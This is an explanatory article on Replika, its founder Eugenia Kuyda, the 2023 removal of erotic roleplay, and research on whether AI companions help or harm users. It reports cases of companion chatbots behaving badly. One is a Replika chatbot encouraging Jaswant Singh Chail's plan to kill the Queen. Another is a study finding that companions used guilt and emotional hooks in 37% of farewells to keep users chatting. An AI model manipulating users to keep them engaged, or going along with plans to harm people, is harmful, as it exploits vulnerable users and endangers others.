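# Eugenia Kuyda's influence on AI companions and the debate about them

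## How Replika became the standard example of an AI companion

Eugenia Kuyda, a Russian-born entrepreneur and former journalist, co-founded Luka, the San Francisco company that released Replika in November 2017. Replika is an AI companion, a chatbot designed for a continuing personal relationship with its user, as friend, partner or confidant. Several rival companions have more users, but Replika is the example journalists, psychologists and regulators usually cite of a chatbot that people become attached to, and Kuyda is usually the person they ask about it.

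A new Replika user names a character, chooses its looks and personality, and starts talking to it by text or voice. The software stores what the user tells it, brings it up again later, and sends messages unprompted. Replika's website calls the character "the AI friend to do life with". Talking to the character as a friend is free. A subscription lets the user change its status to partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and adds features such as voice calls. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists the prices as $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or $299.99 for life. The distinction between free friends and paid partners matters for almost every number that people quote about Replika's users.

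### From a dead friend's messages to Replika 2.0

Kuyda's team began building chatbot technology in 2013, years before ChatGPT, and an early product recommended restaurants. In Platformer's *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore*, an interview with the journalist Casey Newton, Kuyda recalls "struggling to find a consumer application". In 2015, Kuyda's best friend, Roman Mazurenko, died in a car accident. Kuyda used text messages Mazurenko had sent to build a chatbot that friends and relatives could talk to.

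Kuyda drew a technically modest product idea from this. The language models of 2016, when work on Replika started, mostly produced non sequiturs. A chatbot that could hold a good conversation was not yet possible, but one that seemed to listen might be enough for many people. Kuyda frankly describes this as a bet on "human vulnerabilities" more than on technical capabilities, a description that a critic of AI companions could also use.

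Many people downloaded Replika during the COVID lockdowns. One user from those years was Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who had temporarily closed the business and was lonely at home. Butterworth's story was later reported around the world in connection with the events of February 2023.

In 2025 Kuyda handed the role of chief executive to Dmytro Klochko and left to found Wabi, a platform where people make small apps by describing what they want. Kuyda told Newton that ten years of working on a chatbot had led her to believe that chat cannot be the main way people use AI. She was also attracted by the prospect of a team of 10 to 15 people instead of more than 100. Wabi opened a shared assistant for group chats to the public on 19 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (2026). Luka also launched Replika 2.0 in 2026,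 the first full rebuild of the app, with 3D avatars, live video calls and a new memory system.

### Counting the users

Replika had 2 million users by January 2018 and, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, over 10 million by 2022. Kuyda put the total above 30 million in August 2024. It passed 40 million in 2025, and the company's website now lists more than 42 million. These are company counts of everyone who ever joined, including people who have since stopped using the app.

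The number of people who actually use Replika is far smaller and has hardly changed. Kahn (2023) reported in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* that, by the company's figures, Replika had 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers in July of that year. So one active user in four paid, a high share for an app that anyone can use for free.

That ratio is uncertain. Four months earlier, the company had told Reuters that it had 2 million "total users", of whom 250,000 paid (Anna Tong, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*). More than 10 million people had joined by then, so the 2 million was presumably a count of active users too. On those numbers, one user in eight paid. Either subscriptions doubled between March and July 2023, straight after the worst customer revolt in the company's history, or the company counted differently. The published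 figures don't show which. Reporters kept using the July numbers anyway. A year later, *AI chatbots are stereotyped as for lonely men* (Hinchliffe and Abrams, 2024) gave the same figures of 2 million users and 500,000 subscribers.

Replika is better known than its size would suggest. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) puts it at 2.5 million users, compared with 4 million for Chai, 28 million active users for Character.AI and over 660 million for the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce. Some of Replika's fame comes from its early start and its founder's memorable story. Most of the rest, at least among researchers, comes from how Luka treated its customers in February 2023.

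### The February 2023 change

By early 2023 many subscribers used Replika for erotic roleplay, which is sexual conversation acted out in text with the chatbot. Butterworth had designed a pink-haired character called Lily Rose, and over three years their exchanges had gone from friendship to romance to sex. They were "married" in the app, and Lily Rose sometimes sent nearly nude "selfies". Luka had encouraged at least some of this by advertising "NSFW" ("not suitable for work") pictures and experimenting with sending users "hot selfies".

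On 3 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without telling them. Characters that had engaged in erotic roleplay the day before now answered sexual messages with stock lines such as "let's change the subject". In Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, a researcher named Rocha describes the new replies as corporate-sounding scripts, sometimes legal in tone, triggered by particular words. Butterworth would see glimpses of the old Lily Rose before the coldness returned, perhaps because Luka kept adjusting the filters.

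Users posted screenshots on Reddit, Facebook and Discord of their characters turning them down. Many wrote that Luka had "lobotomized" their Replikas. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. "The person I knew is gone," another customer, Andrew McCarroll, told Tong. Even people on the free version, who had never had access to erotic roleplay, complained that their Replika's personality had changed, which suggests that users were upset about more than the loss of sex.

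Kuyda first defended the decision by telling Reuters that it had nothing to do with the Italian order or pressure from investors. She said Luka wanted to set safety and ethical standards and to draw the line at "PG-13 romance". The company had never promised adult content, she said, and users had found their own way to unfiltered conversations that the product "wasn't originally built for". Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, who by then ran a competing company, contradicted this last claim. He said that sexting and roleplay were part of the business model, and that Replika emphasised them once it saw that they sold subscriptions. Kuyda disputed this but acknowledged the advertisements and the selfies. As a competitor, Rodichev had reasons to say this, but the advertisements are hard to reconcile with Kuyda's claim that users had taken up a use the company never intended.

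The evidence is more mixed on whether the Italian order prompted the removal. De Freitas and colleagues present the removal as a response to the order, and the timing fits. But when Luka later decided which customers to compensate, it used a cutoff of 1 February, two days before the order. The change may already have been under way, or Luka may have chosen the first of the month only for convenience.

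Kuyda reversed course on Friday 24 March 2023, announcing in a Facebook post that everyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. Butterworth, one of these users, switched Lily Rose back at three in the morning. The Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, a Reuters story, quotes the post as saying that the only remedy was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". A week earlier Kuyda had said that users were never meant to get that involved, but now the company was calling the characters partners and treating their loss as an injury it had caused.

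Newer customers did not get the option, but Luka promised them a separate romantic app, which it released within months as Blush. On Saturday, less than a day after the Friday evening post, Kuyda also said that only a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had gone back to the old version. Because so little time had passed, that figure mostly reflects how many users had seen the post on Facebook or Reddit overnight.

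### What researchers made of it

The episode was useful to psychologists because they could not ethically take away thousands of people's romantic partners to study the effects, and Luka had just done something close to that on a known date. The review article *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* calls it a natural experiment, and most of the research literature treats it as one.

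For the main study, a working paper, a team led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School collected every archived post from January and February 2023 in Reddit communities with "replika" in their name, a total of 12,793 posts by 3,784 users. Software sorted the posts by tone and emotion. Before 3 February, there were 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards, there were 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day. There was no similar change in the same weeks of 2022 or in the weeks around another Replika update in June 2023. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321.

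Posts that touched on mental health rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Later writers often quote this fivefold increase in share, but it rests on only 63 of 9,721 posts, found by searching for phrases such as "I feel alone". The researchers' reading of individual posts is more persuasive. Of 100 posts that the software had marked as sad, 65 did express sadness, 60 tied it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing the Replika altogether.

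Researchers tested whether people would mourn a chatbot or just be annoyed at losing a product they paid for by asking 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale of mourning, Replika scored 64, a favourite game character 55 and a pet 75. Replika scored about the same as a favourite app or a car on disappointment, but higher on mourning. In another survey, 101 users rated Replika as closer than a close friend, though not as close as a close family member. Both samples came from Replika's online communities, which are likely to attract the most devoted users.

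Reddit posts alone cannot prove that the update caused the distress, as the paper concedes. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) nevertheless cites the mental health counts from those posts as the "first causal evidence" of harm. The causal evidence comes from an experiment with an imaginary update. Some of the 320 users of various companion apps read that their companion had turned cold overnight, while others read that nothing had changed. Mourning averaged 51 in the first group and 8 in the second. The average was 39 when the scenario also let users go back to the original companion, as Luka eventually had. This gives some support to Kuyda's remedy but suggests that it does not repair all of the harm. Responses to an imaginary update are also weaker evidence than responses to a real one.

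The published version, which came out in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, adds a comparison with ChatGPT. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users found warm, with the cooler GPT-5. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, summarises the results from 54,861 Reddit posts in the 30 days before and after each update:

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
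| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mention mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Replika users reacted more strongly, as one would expect of an app that sells intimacy. But OpenAI had advertised its change in advance and Luka had not, so surprise may explain part of the gap. The size of Replika's jump in negative posts also depends on how one samples and sorts the posts. The daily counts in the working paper imply that about 25% were negative before the change, nearly twice the 13% in the published study. De Freitas also points out that the method detects language, not clinical symptoms, and that people who post on Reddit are likely to be heavy users.

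OpenAI went through the same sequence as Luka, but faster. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within days to bring GPT-4o back, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a study suggesting that not all such anger is grief. A Syracuse University researcher examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found that about 27% showed emotional attachment. The researcher concluded that people protested mainly because OpenAI had forced the switch on them. Replika's customers had also complained that a change was forced on them.

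### The stories journalists tell

The oldest story about Replika is that Kuyda lost a friend and turned her grief into a product. Newton first told it in *The Verge* and was still telling it in 2026. Kuyda has never disowned the story and has found it useful. In March 2023, when Reuters asked about sex, part of the answer was that the app was originally meant to bring back a lost friend.

Nearly every article about Replika mentions *Her*, the 2013 film in which a lonely man falls in love with an operating system. Kuletskaya (2026) still paired the two in *Близость по запросу* ("Intimacy on Demand"), a November column for the Russian radio station Kommersant FM. De Freitas and colleagues borrowed the film's plot for an experiment in which users imagined an upgraded companion that was "deeply in love with over 600 other users". Mourning rose from 14 points to 40, although participants agreed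 the upgrade had made the software more capable.

The film *Her* evokes the stereotype of the lonely man with an AI girlfriend. Hinchliffe and Abrams report Kuyda's reply that Replika has "a lot" of female users. One left an abusive relationship after experiencing a healthy one with a chatbot, and another relied on Replika during postpartum depression. Kuyda adds that women lead much of the company: "These products are built by women." The surveys partly support her account of the users. Women made up 23% of the sample from Replika's Reddit communities (average age 31) and 42% of the sample from the company's official channels (average age 51). Men were the majority in both, but the users in the second survey were much older and more mixed in gender than the stereotype suggests.

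Stories about people marrying chatbots make the best headlines, and Luka contributed to them by selling "spouse" as a relationship setting. Kuyda has grown steadily more relaxed about such relationships. In July 2023 Kuyda told a *Fortune* conference that the stigma would fade as it had for online dating, and that a romance with an AI could be a "stepping stone" to one with a human being. In June 2024 Kuyda framed the question as whether these relationships make people feel better over time and readier to connect with others. By August 2024, seventeen months after the talk of "PG-13 romance", Kuyda was telling Nilay Patel of *The Verge* that marrying a chatbot can be all right.

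On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail climbed the walls of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told police, "I am here to kill the Queen." He had started using Replika earlier that month and had discussed the plan with it at length, in exchanges that were partly sexual. When he asked how to reach the royal family inside the castle, the chatbot replied that this was "not impossible" and that "We have to find a way." Prosecutors argued in 2023 that the chatbot had bolstered Chail, which is a narrower claim than saying it gave him the idea. The trouble in this case was that the companion went along with his plan, whereas users suffered in February 2023 because their companions stopped going along with them.

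### How many users are romantic?

The figures on romantic use of Replika seem to contradict each other. An often-quoted figure is that 60% of paying users have a romantic relationship with their chatbot, but the company has given the impression that such users are few. Kahn wrote of a "small but devoted set" who were angry about the filters, and company representatives said in 2023 that explicit chats had made up just 5% of conversations.

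These figures measure different things. The 5% is the share of conversations that are sexual, but a user can be in love with a character and spend most evenings talking to it about work. The 60% is a share of subscribers, who are probably more likely than other users to have a romantic relationship with their Replika, since choosing "partner" or "spouse" requires a subscription. Writers who repeat the 60% figure usually cite press articles, from *Forbes* in March 2018 and *Bloomberg* in March 2023, and tend not to give its date or sample size.

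If the 60% figure is right and held in mid-2023, about 300,000 of the 500,000 subscribers were in romantic relationships, equal to 15% of the 2 million active users. With the Reuters figure of 250,000 subscribers, it would be 7.5%. These percentages are minimums, since free users can flirt too. Still, most subscribers could be there for romance even if most users are not. Because Replika depends on subscriptions, what subscribers want matters more commercially, which makes Rodichev's account of the business model easier to believe.

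De Freitas and colleagues apply another figure for romantic use, "roughly half", to Replika users in general, citing a 2022 work by De Freitas and Tempest Keller. *Alignment Is Not Enough* turns this into a claim that half of all users have "designated" their AI as a romantic partner. That cannot be right if designating a partner requires a subscription and at most a quarter of active users have one. The figure makes more sense as a share of subscribers, or as the share of users who describe the relationship as romantic whatever the app's setting. The two surveys of Replika users are consistent with this, since 37% and 49% of respondents saw their Replika as a partner, and many of them were paying customers from fan communities.

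In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used three language models to classify 5,504 Reddit posts from communities devoted to Replika and several of its competitors. Only 45% concerned the writer's own relationship with a chatbot. Of the 970 posts that were mainly about that relationship, roughly 46% were about romance, 46% about companionship, and 8% about sex. Fabes counted posts, not people, so one user could account for many of them.

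## The dispute over companions as wellbeing tools

Kuyda agrees that people become attached to Replika and argues that this is why it works. She says that many people have nobody who listens to them, and that a companion that listens without judging can make them less lonely and readier to deal with others. Critics answer that the same attachment keeps customers paying whether or not it does them any good. In a randomised trial of Replika, three weeks of daily chats made no difference, on average, to how lonely people were. But the trial could provide little evidence about the most attached users, whom both sides argue about.

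### Kuyda's argument

Kuyda made her fullest case for AI companions as wellbeing tools in a 2025 TED talk, *Can AI companions help heal loneliness?* She said loneliness raises the risk of an early death by 50%, and she blamed phones and social media for it, not AI companions. Simpol's *The promise, peril of AI companionship*, which quotes much of the talk, repeats her examples of people Replika has helped. One is a widower who, after 40 years of marriage, found the confidence to meet people and date again. Another user looks after a paralysed husband and talks to the chatbot for comfort. Kuyda also spoke on BBC Radio 4 about people with disabilities who need a connection, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*. Some of these people may have nobody else to talk to.

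Her explanation of why this helps comes from psychotherapy. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, summarised in Summify's *Eugenia Kuyda*, she said that meaningful connection rests on empathy and "unconditional positive regard". That phrase is associated with the American psychologist Carl Rogers, who thought that people change when a therapist accepts them without judgement, understands them and is genuine with them. A chatbot is endlessly patient and can at least imitate understanding. Kuyda also doesn't think the listener has to be human. In *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, an October 2025 interview, she told Rödder that people have deep relationships with their dogs and cats.

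The last step in the argument is that a good companion helps people reconnect with each other. Some users say this happened to them. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) quotes one who wrote that after dating a Replika "I started to feel confident enough to try dating in real life". In the talk, Kuyda imagined a companion that tells its user to get off Twitter and go outside, suggests writing to a neglected friend, and helps settle a quarrel with a partner.

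In the same talk, Kuyda called AI companions "potentially the most dangerous tech that humans ever created". She warned that people would have little reason to bother with one another if a companion knew and adapted to them better than any person could. She expects this to happen if companies design for engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. She said relationships that keep people addicted are nearly always unhealthy, yet the industry praises high engagement.

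Kuyda also advised against companions for children, who have plenty of chances to make friends at school, until the industry knows that it is "doing a great job with adults". Replika asks new users for their age but does not make them prove it. When Rödder raised this, Kuyda replied that most users are over 30 and that people don't want to hand over their ID.

### Flourishing as the measure of success

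Kuyda proposes judging a companion by whether its users' lives go better, instead of by engagement. Glasp's *Can AI Companions Help Combat Loneliness?* (2025), a summary of the talk, calls this a "human flourishing metric". Kuyda defines flourishing as a state in which all aspects of life are good, and lists meaning and purpose, close social connections, happiness, life satisfaction, and mental and physical health.

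Wellbeing is much harder to measure than engagement. An app automatically records how long people use it, but to find out whether they have close friends or a sense of purpose, the company has to ask them repeatedly. It also has to ask similar people who don't use the app, because people's lives change for many other reasons. A company that took the metric seriously would also sometimes have to count a customer's departure as a success.

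Luka does not appear to have published any results on such a metric. The obvious place for them was *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life*, the manifesto that Kuyda's successor issued with the rebuilt app in May 2026 (Klochko, 2026). Klochko adopts Kuyda's framing completely, writing that Luka wants to help users "flourish in real life" and has built the update around this "single goal", with a companion that knows the people in a user's life and suggests getting in touch with them. But the manifesto gives no figures on whether users are flourishing. It includes two quotations from users, credited to Guingrich and Graziano (2023), *Chatbots as social companions*, and to Ta, Griffith and colleagues (2020), *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, which analysed 1,854 app reviews and the written answers of 66 users.

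Others outside Luka have expressed similar views, apparently independently of Kuyda. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argues in KQED's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers (with Pat Pataranutaporn)* that AI should be judged by how well it improves people's lives, not by short-term engagement. Advice from Harvard University on AI and flourishing is that technology should point people back to human relationships. Flourish, a smaller rival, markets itself as a "24/7 Wellness Buddy" and is a public benefit corporation, a company legally set up with a social purpose.

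### The critics' case

Genuineness is the hardest of Rogers's three conditions for a chatbot to meet. Replika's App Store page has advertised a companion "here to make you feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you". De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) quote this line in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* and point out that such systems cannot feel concern for anyone. Yet their experiments suggest that feeling heard is the main reason talking to a companion relieves loneliness. If so, the comfort depends on a partly false impression, and strengthening that impression also strengthens users' attachment.

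For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Part of the appeal was the chatbots' constant availability and "inexhaustible tolerance", which no human friend can match. Replika's relationship settings and its memory of what users say further encourage intimacy.

In *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (2022), Laestadius and colleagues studied 582 posts about mental health from Replika's Reddit community. They found that some users depended on the chatbot emotionally and felt obliged to look after it, as if it had needs of its own. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary of the paper, such dependence could harm users' mental health even when the relationship also helped them. The posts illustrate what this dependence is like, but researchers can't use them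 to estimate how common it is.

People did not need sophisticated software to bond with a chatbot. In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) examined 14,081 Reddit comments about Replika from before 2021, when its conversation was much cruder, and found that ordinary bugs already upset users. About half of the comments contained intimate language such as "I love", although the researchers had chosen comments partly by searching for such words. Kuyda bet early on that a chatbot only had to seem to listen, and she was evidently right. But critics can fairly reply that if people bond with a chatbot that converses badly, the bond is little evidence of whether it is good for them.

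Rödder suggested to Kuyda that charging for intimacy ties users more closely to the app. "If it helps you feel better – why not?" Kuyda answered. But customers also keep paying if they feel worse without it, and many did feel worse after the February 2023 change. Replika has also awarded users experience points for talking to it, a standard way to increase engagement that is hard to reconcile with the TED talk. In Kuyda's defence, a subscription business has less reason to maximise hours of use than one that sells advertising, as some of Replika's rivals do, though it still loses revenue when a monthly subscriber recovers and leaves.

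### Thirty students

Luka's side most often cites the finding that 30 of 1,006 students surveyed, or 3%, wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. It comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024). In late 2021 the Stanford team surveyed adult students who had used Replika for more than a month, and paid each of them with a $20 gift card. The team had not asked whether Replika had prevented a suicide attempt. One student called Replika "solely responsible" for their survival on at least one occasion.

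The thirty statements deserve to be taken seriously, but they cannot establish how many lives Replika saved. Without a comparison group of similar students who did not use the app, nobody can tell how many of the thirty would have held back from suicide without it. The survey left out people who had given up on Replika within a month, and it could not include anyone who had died. Because it did not ask about suicide, it also doesn't show how many students had suicidal thoughts, or whether Replika made those thoughts worse for some. The thirty were 3% of everyone who answered, but Kuyda's claim in the TED talk that Replika "curbs suicidal ideation in 3 percent of cases" sounds like a success rate among suicidal people.

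Replika was also a different product in 2021. Clinical psychologists had written scripts for its therapeutic exchanges, and it referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. Companion apps in general have weaker safeguards. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the field, discusses the Stanford result alongside a test in which none of 29 commercial chatbots responded adequately to a crisis.

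The students' accounts of their social lives favour Kuyda's position. Among those outside the group of thirty, 23% said that Replika had stimulated their relationships with people, 8% said that it had displaced them, and 69% reported neither. The 2026 manifesto makes a much stronger claim, that researchers at Stanford and Harvard found "again and again" that Replika deepens human connection.

Guingrich and Graziano's 2023 survey is more positive still. The two Princeton researchers questioned 82 Replika users, recruited through Reddit, and 135 people who did not use companions and had to imagine using one. On a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), users rated Replika's effect on their social interactions at 5.2 on average, on family and friends at 4.8, and on self-esteem at 5.6. Non-users expected scores of around 4, the neutral point. The survey is easier to discount, though,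 because people who find a chatbot harmful tend not to stay in its fan community. Even these users were lukewarm about depending on Replika a lot, averaging 3.9 when asked whether it would be good or bad.

### "With Harvard" and "published in Nature"

Kuyda told Rödder that "a study we did with Harvard that was published in Nature" showed that Replika can reduce loneliness and suicidal thoughts. No paper fits this description. The finding on suicidal thoughts came from Stanford and appeared in *npj Mental Health Research*, a specialist journal from the publisher of *Nature*. In the TED talk, Kuyda had correctly credited Stanford but also named *Nature* as the journal. The Harvard paper on loneliness came out as a Harvard Business School working paper. De Freitas's group at Harvard now has an article about Replika in a *Nature* journal, but it dates from 2026 and is the one about users in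 mourning.

"We did" also overstates Luka's role in the two studies. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI funded the student survey, according to an *Author Correction* (2024). Harvard Business School helped to fund the loneliness paper, which declares no competing interests. Luka did have some part in both. The Stanford team invited people on "a list of app users", which presumably came from the company, and the Harvard team says an interview with Replika's chief executive and investors inspired its research.

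The Harvard team's main long-running experiment tested a companion based on OpenAI's GPT-4, not Replika. Participants talked to it for 15 minutes a day for a week. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes this design and reuses data from 314 of the participants. Loneliness fell consistently over the week. In a separate one-session experiment, a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube. Kuyda could cite these results as support for the idea of a companion, but they do not show that Replika works.

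De Freitas describes a later study by other researchers in which texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person. The comparison somewhat favored the humans, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

### The trial

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (satisfaction with one's friendships, family and community) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. People with poor mental health, low self-esteem or high loneliness did not report larger effects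 than the rest.

The Replika group reported more desire to connect after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. The researchers read the early increase as a wish for contact with other people, which would support Kuyda's argument. But the questions covered only whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and someone whom Replika had left feeling needier would have answered the same way.

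A less noticed result casts doubt on the surveys. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but they scored no better on the separate scale of social health. People who grow fond of a chatbot may sincerely believe it has improved their social life when it hasn't, and surveys of devoted users consist largely of such people.

The trial also provides some evidence against critics' claim that companions are addictive. In a follow-up survey four weeks after it ended, 22% of respondents from the Replika group had kept using the app, compared with 62% from the word-game group. But the participants were paid volunteers who had not sought out a companion. Most people who try Replika may well stop using it, as they do with other apps, while a minority becomes dependent. A trial of this size would probably miss that minority.

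### Dependence and goodbyes

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a larger experiment, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Guingrich and Graziano report that those who spent more time with the chatbot were slightly lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This may be because lonely people talked to it more. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites a survey in which people who used chatbots more were more attached to them, and the more attached reported both higher wellbeing and a less clear sense of who they were.

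The evidence on goodbyes is stronger, because it concerns what the apps do. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the Harvard team examined replies to 1,200 farewells on six apps, including Replika. A language model played the user, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". In 37% of cases the companion replied with some form of emotional pressure. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at a reason to stay, such as a selfie the companion had just taken. The 37% figure is for the six apps combined, not for Replika alone.

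In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Kuyda warned in the TED talk about this kind of increase in engagement, which brings the user no benefit. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, so a company that depends on subscriptions has a commercial reason to avoid them.

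*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were pure storytelling. It looked for signs of overreliance, defined as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or weakens the user's autonomy. Such signs appeared in 72 conversations (63%). Visible harm, such as damage to the user's other relationships, appeared in only 12.

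This suggests that relying heavily on a companion is common and usually does no obvious harm, which is closer to Kuyda's view than to that of the harshest critics. But a transcript shows only the harm that a user mentions to the chatbot, and people who donate their chats may have less to hide. Most of the material came from Character.AI. Half of the chat histories that the researchers could date covered no more than a few hours, too short a time for anyone to become dependent.

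## What rival apps and grief chatbots took from Replika

By the autumn of 2025 there were more than 300 active companion apps, and many of them look a lot like Replika. They offer a named character whose face the user can customise, a memory for personal details and a subscription for extras. Most people who set out to build an artificial friend would think of these features, so the likeness alone doesn't show that anyone copied Kuyda. Better evidence would be a founder who acknowledges Replika's influence, employees or customers who left Luka for a rival, or investors who backed a rival because Replika had shown the idea could work.

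### "We are the Coca-Cola"

When Rödder asked what makes Replika special, Kuyda said, "There are a lot of colas – but we are the Coca-Cola." She thought Luka was one of the first companies to launch a companion app. In an interview with Orchid, an embryo-screening company, she went further and said Replika was "the only one on the market" until better language models brought competitors.

Microsoft released the companion chatbot XiaoIce in China in May 2014, more than three years before Replika. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and Gao, 2018) describes a companion meant to satisfy the need for "communication, affection, and social belonging", which is close to how Kuyda describes Replika. Microsoft tuned XiaoIce to keep conversations going, an engagement target that Kuyda now warns against, and reported an average of 23 turns per session.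 Users told the company that they felt emotionally supported afterwards, according to *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018).

XiaoIce's early start doesn't show that Kuyda copied it, though. She traces her own idea to science-fiction films, which are full of AI companions that nobody had built, and to a chatbot for a bank. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, a February 2023 interview, she recalls taking the bank's prototype around small Russian towns, where a woman who worked in a glass factory cried and said no one talked to her that way. If a banking assistant could have this effect, other companies were likely to discover the same demand eventually. Although the models behind Replika were "complete garbage" at the time, in Kuyda's words, it had a million people on its waiting list before launch, and invitations sold on eBay for $10 to $20, according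 to TBPN Digest's *Eugenia Kuyda on Replika's 12-year journey, the loneliness epidemic* (2025).

The models then improved for everybody. Kuyda says a Google paper about a chatbot called Meena first showed her a model holding a coherent conversation. OpenAI's GPT-3 came next, and later Meta's Llama, and rivals could build on both. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Friends, Real Relationships with Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's Founder & CEO*, recorded in early 2024, she said most people now had access to the same quality of AI and anyone could start a chatbot. Someone would very likely have done so without Replika's example. Replika has a better claim to have shown, years before ChatGPT, that people in the West would pay for a chatbot's company even when it talked badly.

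### Character.AI's separate origins

Character.AI, which has had many times more active users than Replika, began at Google. One of its two founders, Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas), built his first chatbot at age seven and later created Meena, according to *Investing in Character.AI* (2023), in which the venture capital firm a16z announced its stake in the company.

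The other founder, Noam Shazeer, told the story in No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023). Google let employees spend a fifth of their working week on their own projects, and De Freitas used that time to start Meena. He recruited volunteers who neglected their day jobs, and begged colleagues for their computing quota. Shazeer joined in, and the chatbot, renamed LaMDA, became hugely popular inside the company. Google didn't release it, which Shazeer put down to large companies' worries about products that "can say anything", so the two left to start their own company.

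Shazeer wanted to offer many characters because of what he had seen with Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. He argued that a company presenting one personality to the whole world can't let it have opinions, because somebody will take offence, and "you're going to end up just being boring". Character.AI therefore let users invent as many personalities as they liked. Replika avoids the same problem by giving each user a private character. Shazeer never mentions Replika in the interview or credits Kuyda with any influence. Character.AI's founders may still have studied Replika, but they had their own technology and a much older ambition. De Freitas's work on Meena did have a documented influence on Replika.

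People used Character.AI as a companion anyway. Shazeer said that many users were lonely or troubled, and that someone might say a video-game character was now their therapist. Users who sent a message on a given day spent about two hours on the site. The company also blocked pornography, which led to "a bit of protest". Replika and Character.AI were designed differently but ended up with similar customers and some of the same complaints, as one would expect if the demand already existed.

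In June 2023 the investment firm a16z (2023) called Replika "one of the earliest and most well-known examples" of an app for building an AI partner. But it put Character.AI in a separate category and credited the boom to large language models, which it said had "changed the game". The firm had announced its investment in Character.AI three months earlier, so its remark about Replika is poor evidence that Replika's success prompted the investment.

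Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and a buyer won its platform at an auction in December.

### Staff and customers who left

Artem Rodichev, Luka's former head of AI, is the clearest link between the company and a rival. He went on to run a competitor, and he knew from working at Luka which features sold subscriptions.

Luka's customers also had reasons to leave, and in the months after the February 2023 change they could choose among similar apps, including Soulmate, Paradot, Nomi and Kindroid. These apps resemble Replika more closely than Character.AI does, but that could be because they sought the same customers.

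Kuyda says that the most attached users stayed. In an early 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, she imagined one of them explaining, "I'm in love with my Ethan, and I wanna continue". These users could have found erotic roleplay on many other websites, but they wanted it from the same character. She called this attachment a competitive moat, a barrier that stops rivals from taking a company's customers. The argument is plausible, but she gave no figures, and a founder has an incentive to say that customers are loyal. Luka had also restored the previous version for its older customers within two months, so many of them never had to choose. If Kuyda is right, rivals gained mostly newcomers and people with weaker ties to their Replika from the revolt.

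The same attachment is expensive for Luka. In August 2025, the company was still running a small model from 2020 for users who refused to switch to a newer one, according to TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025).

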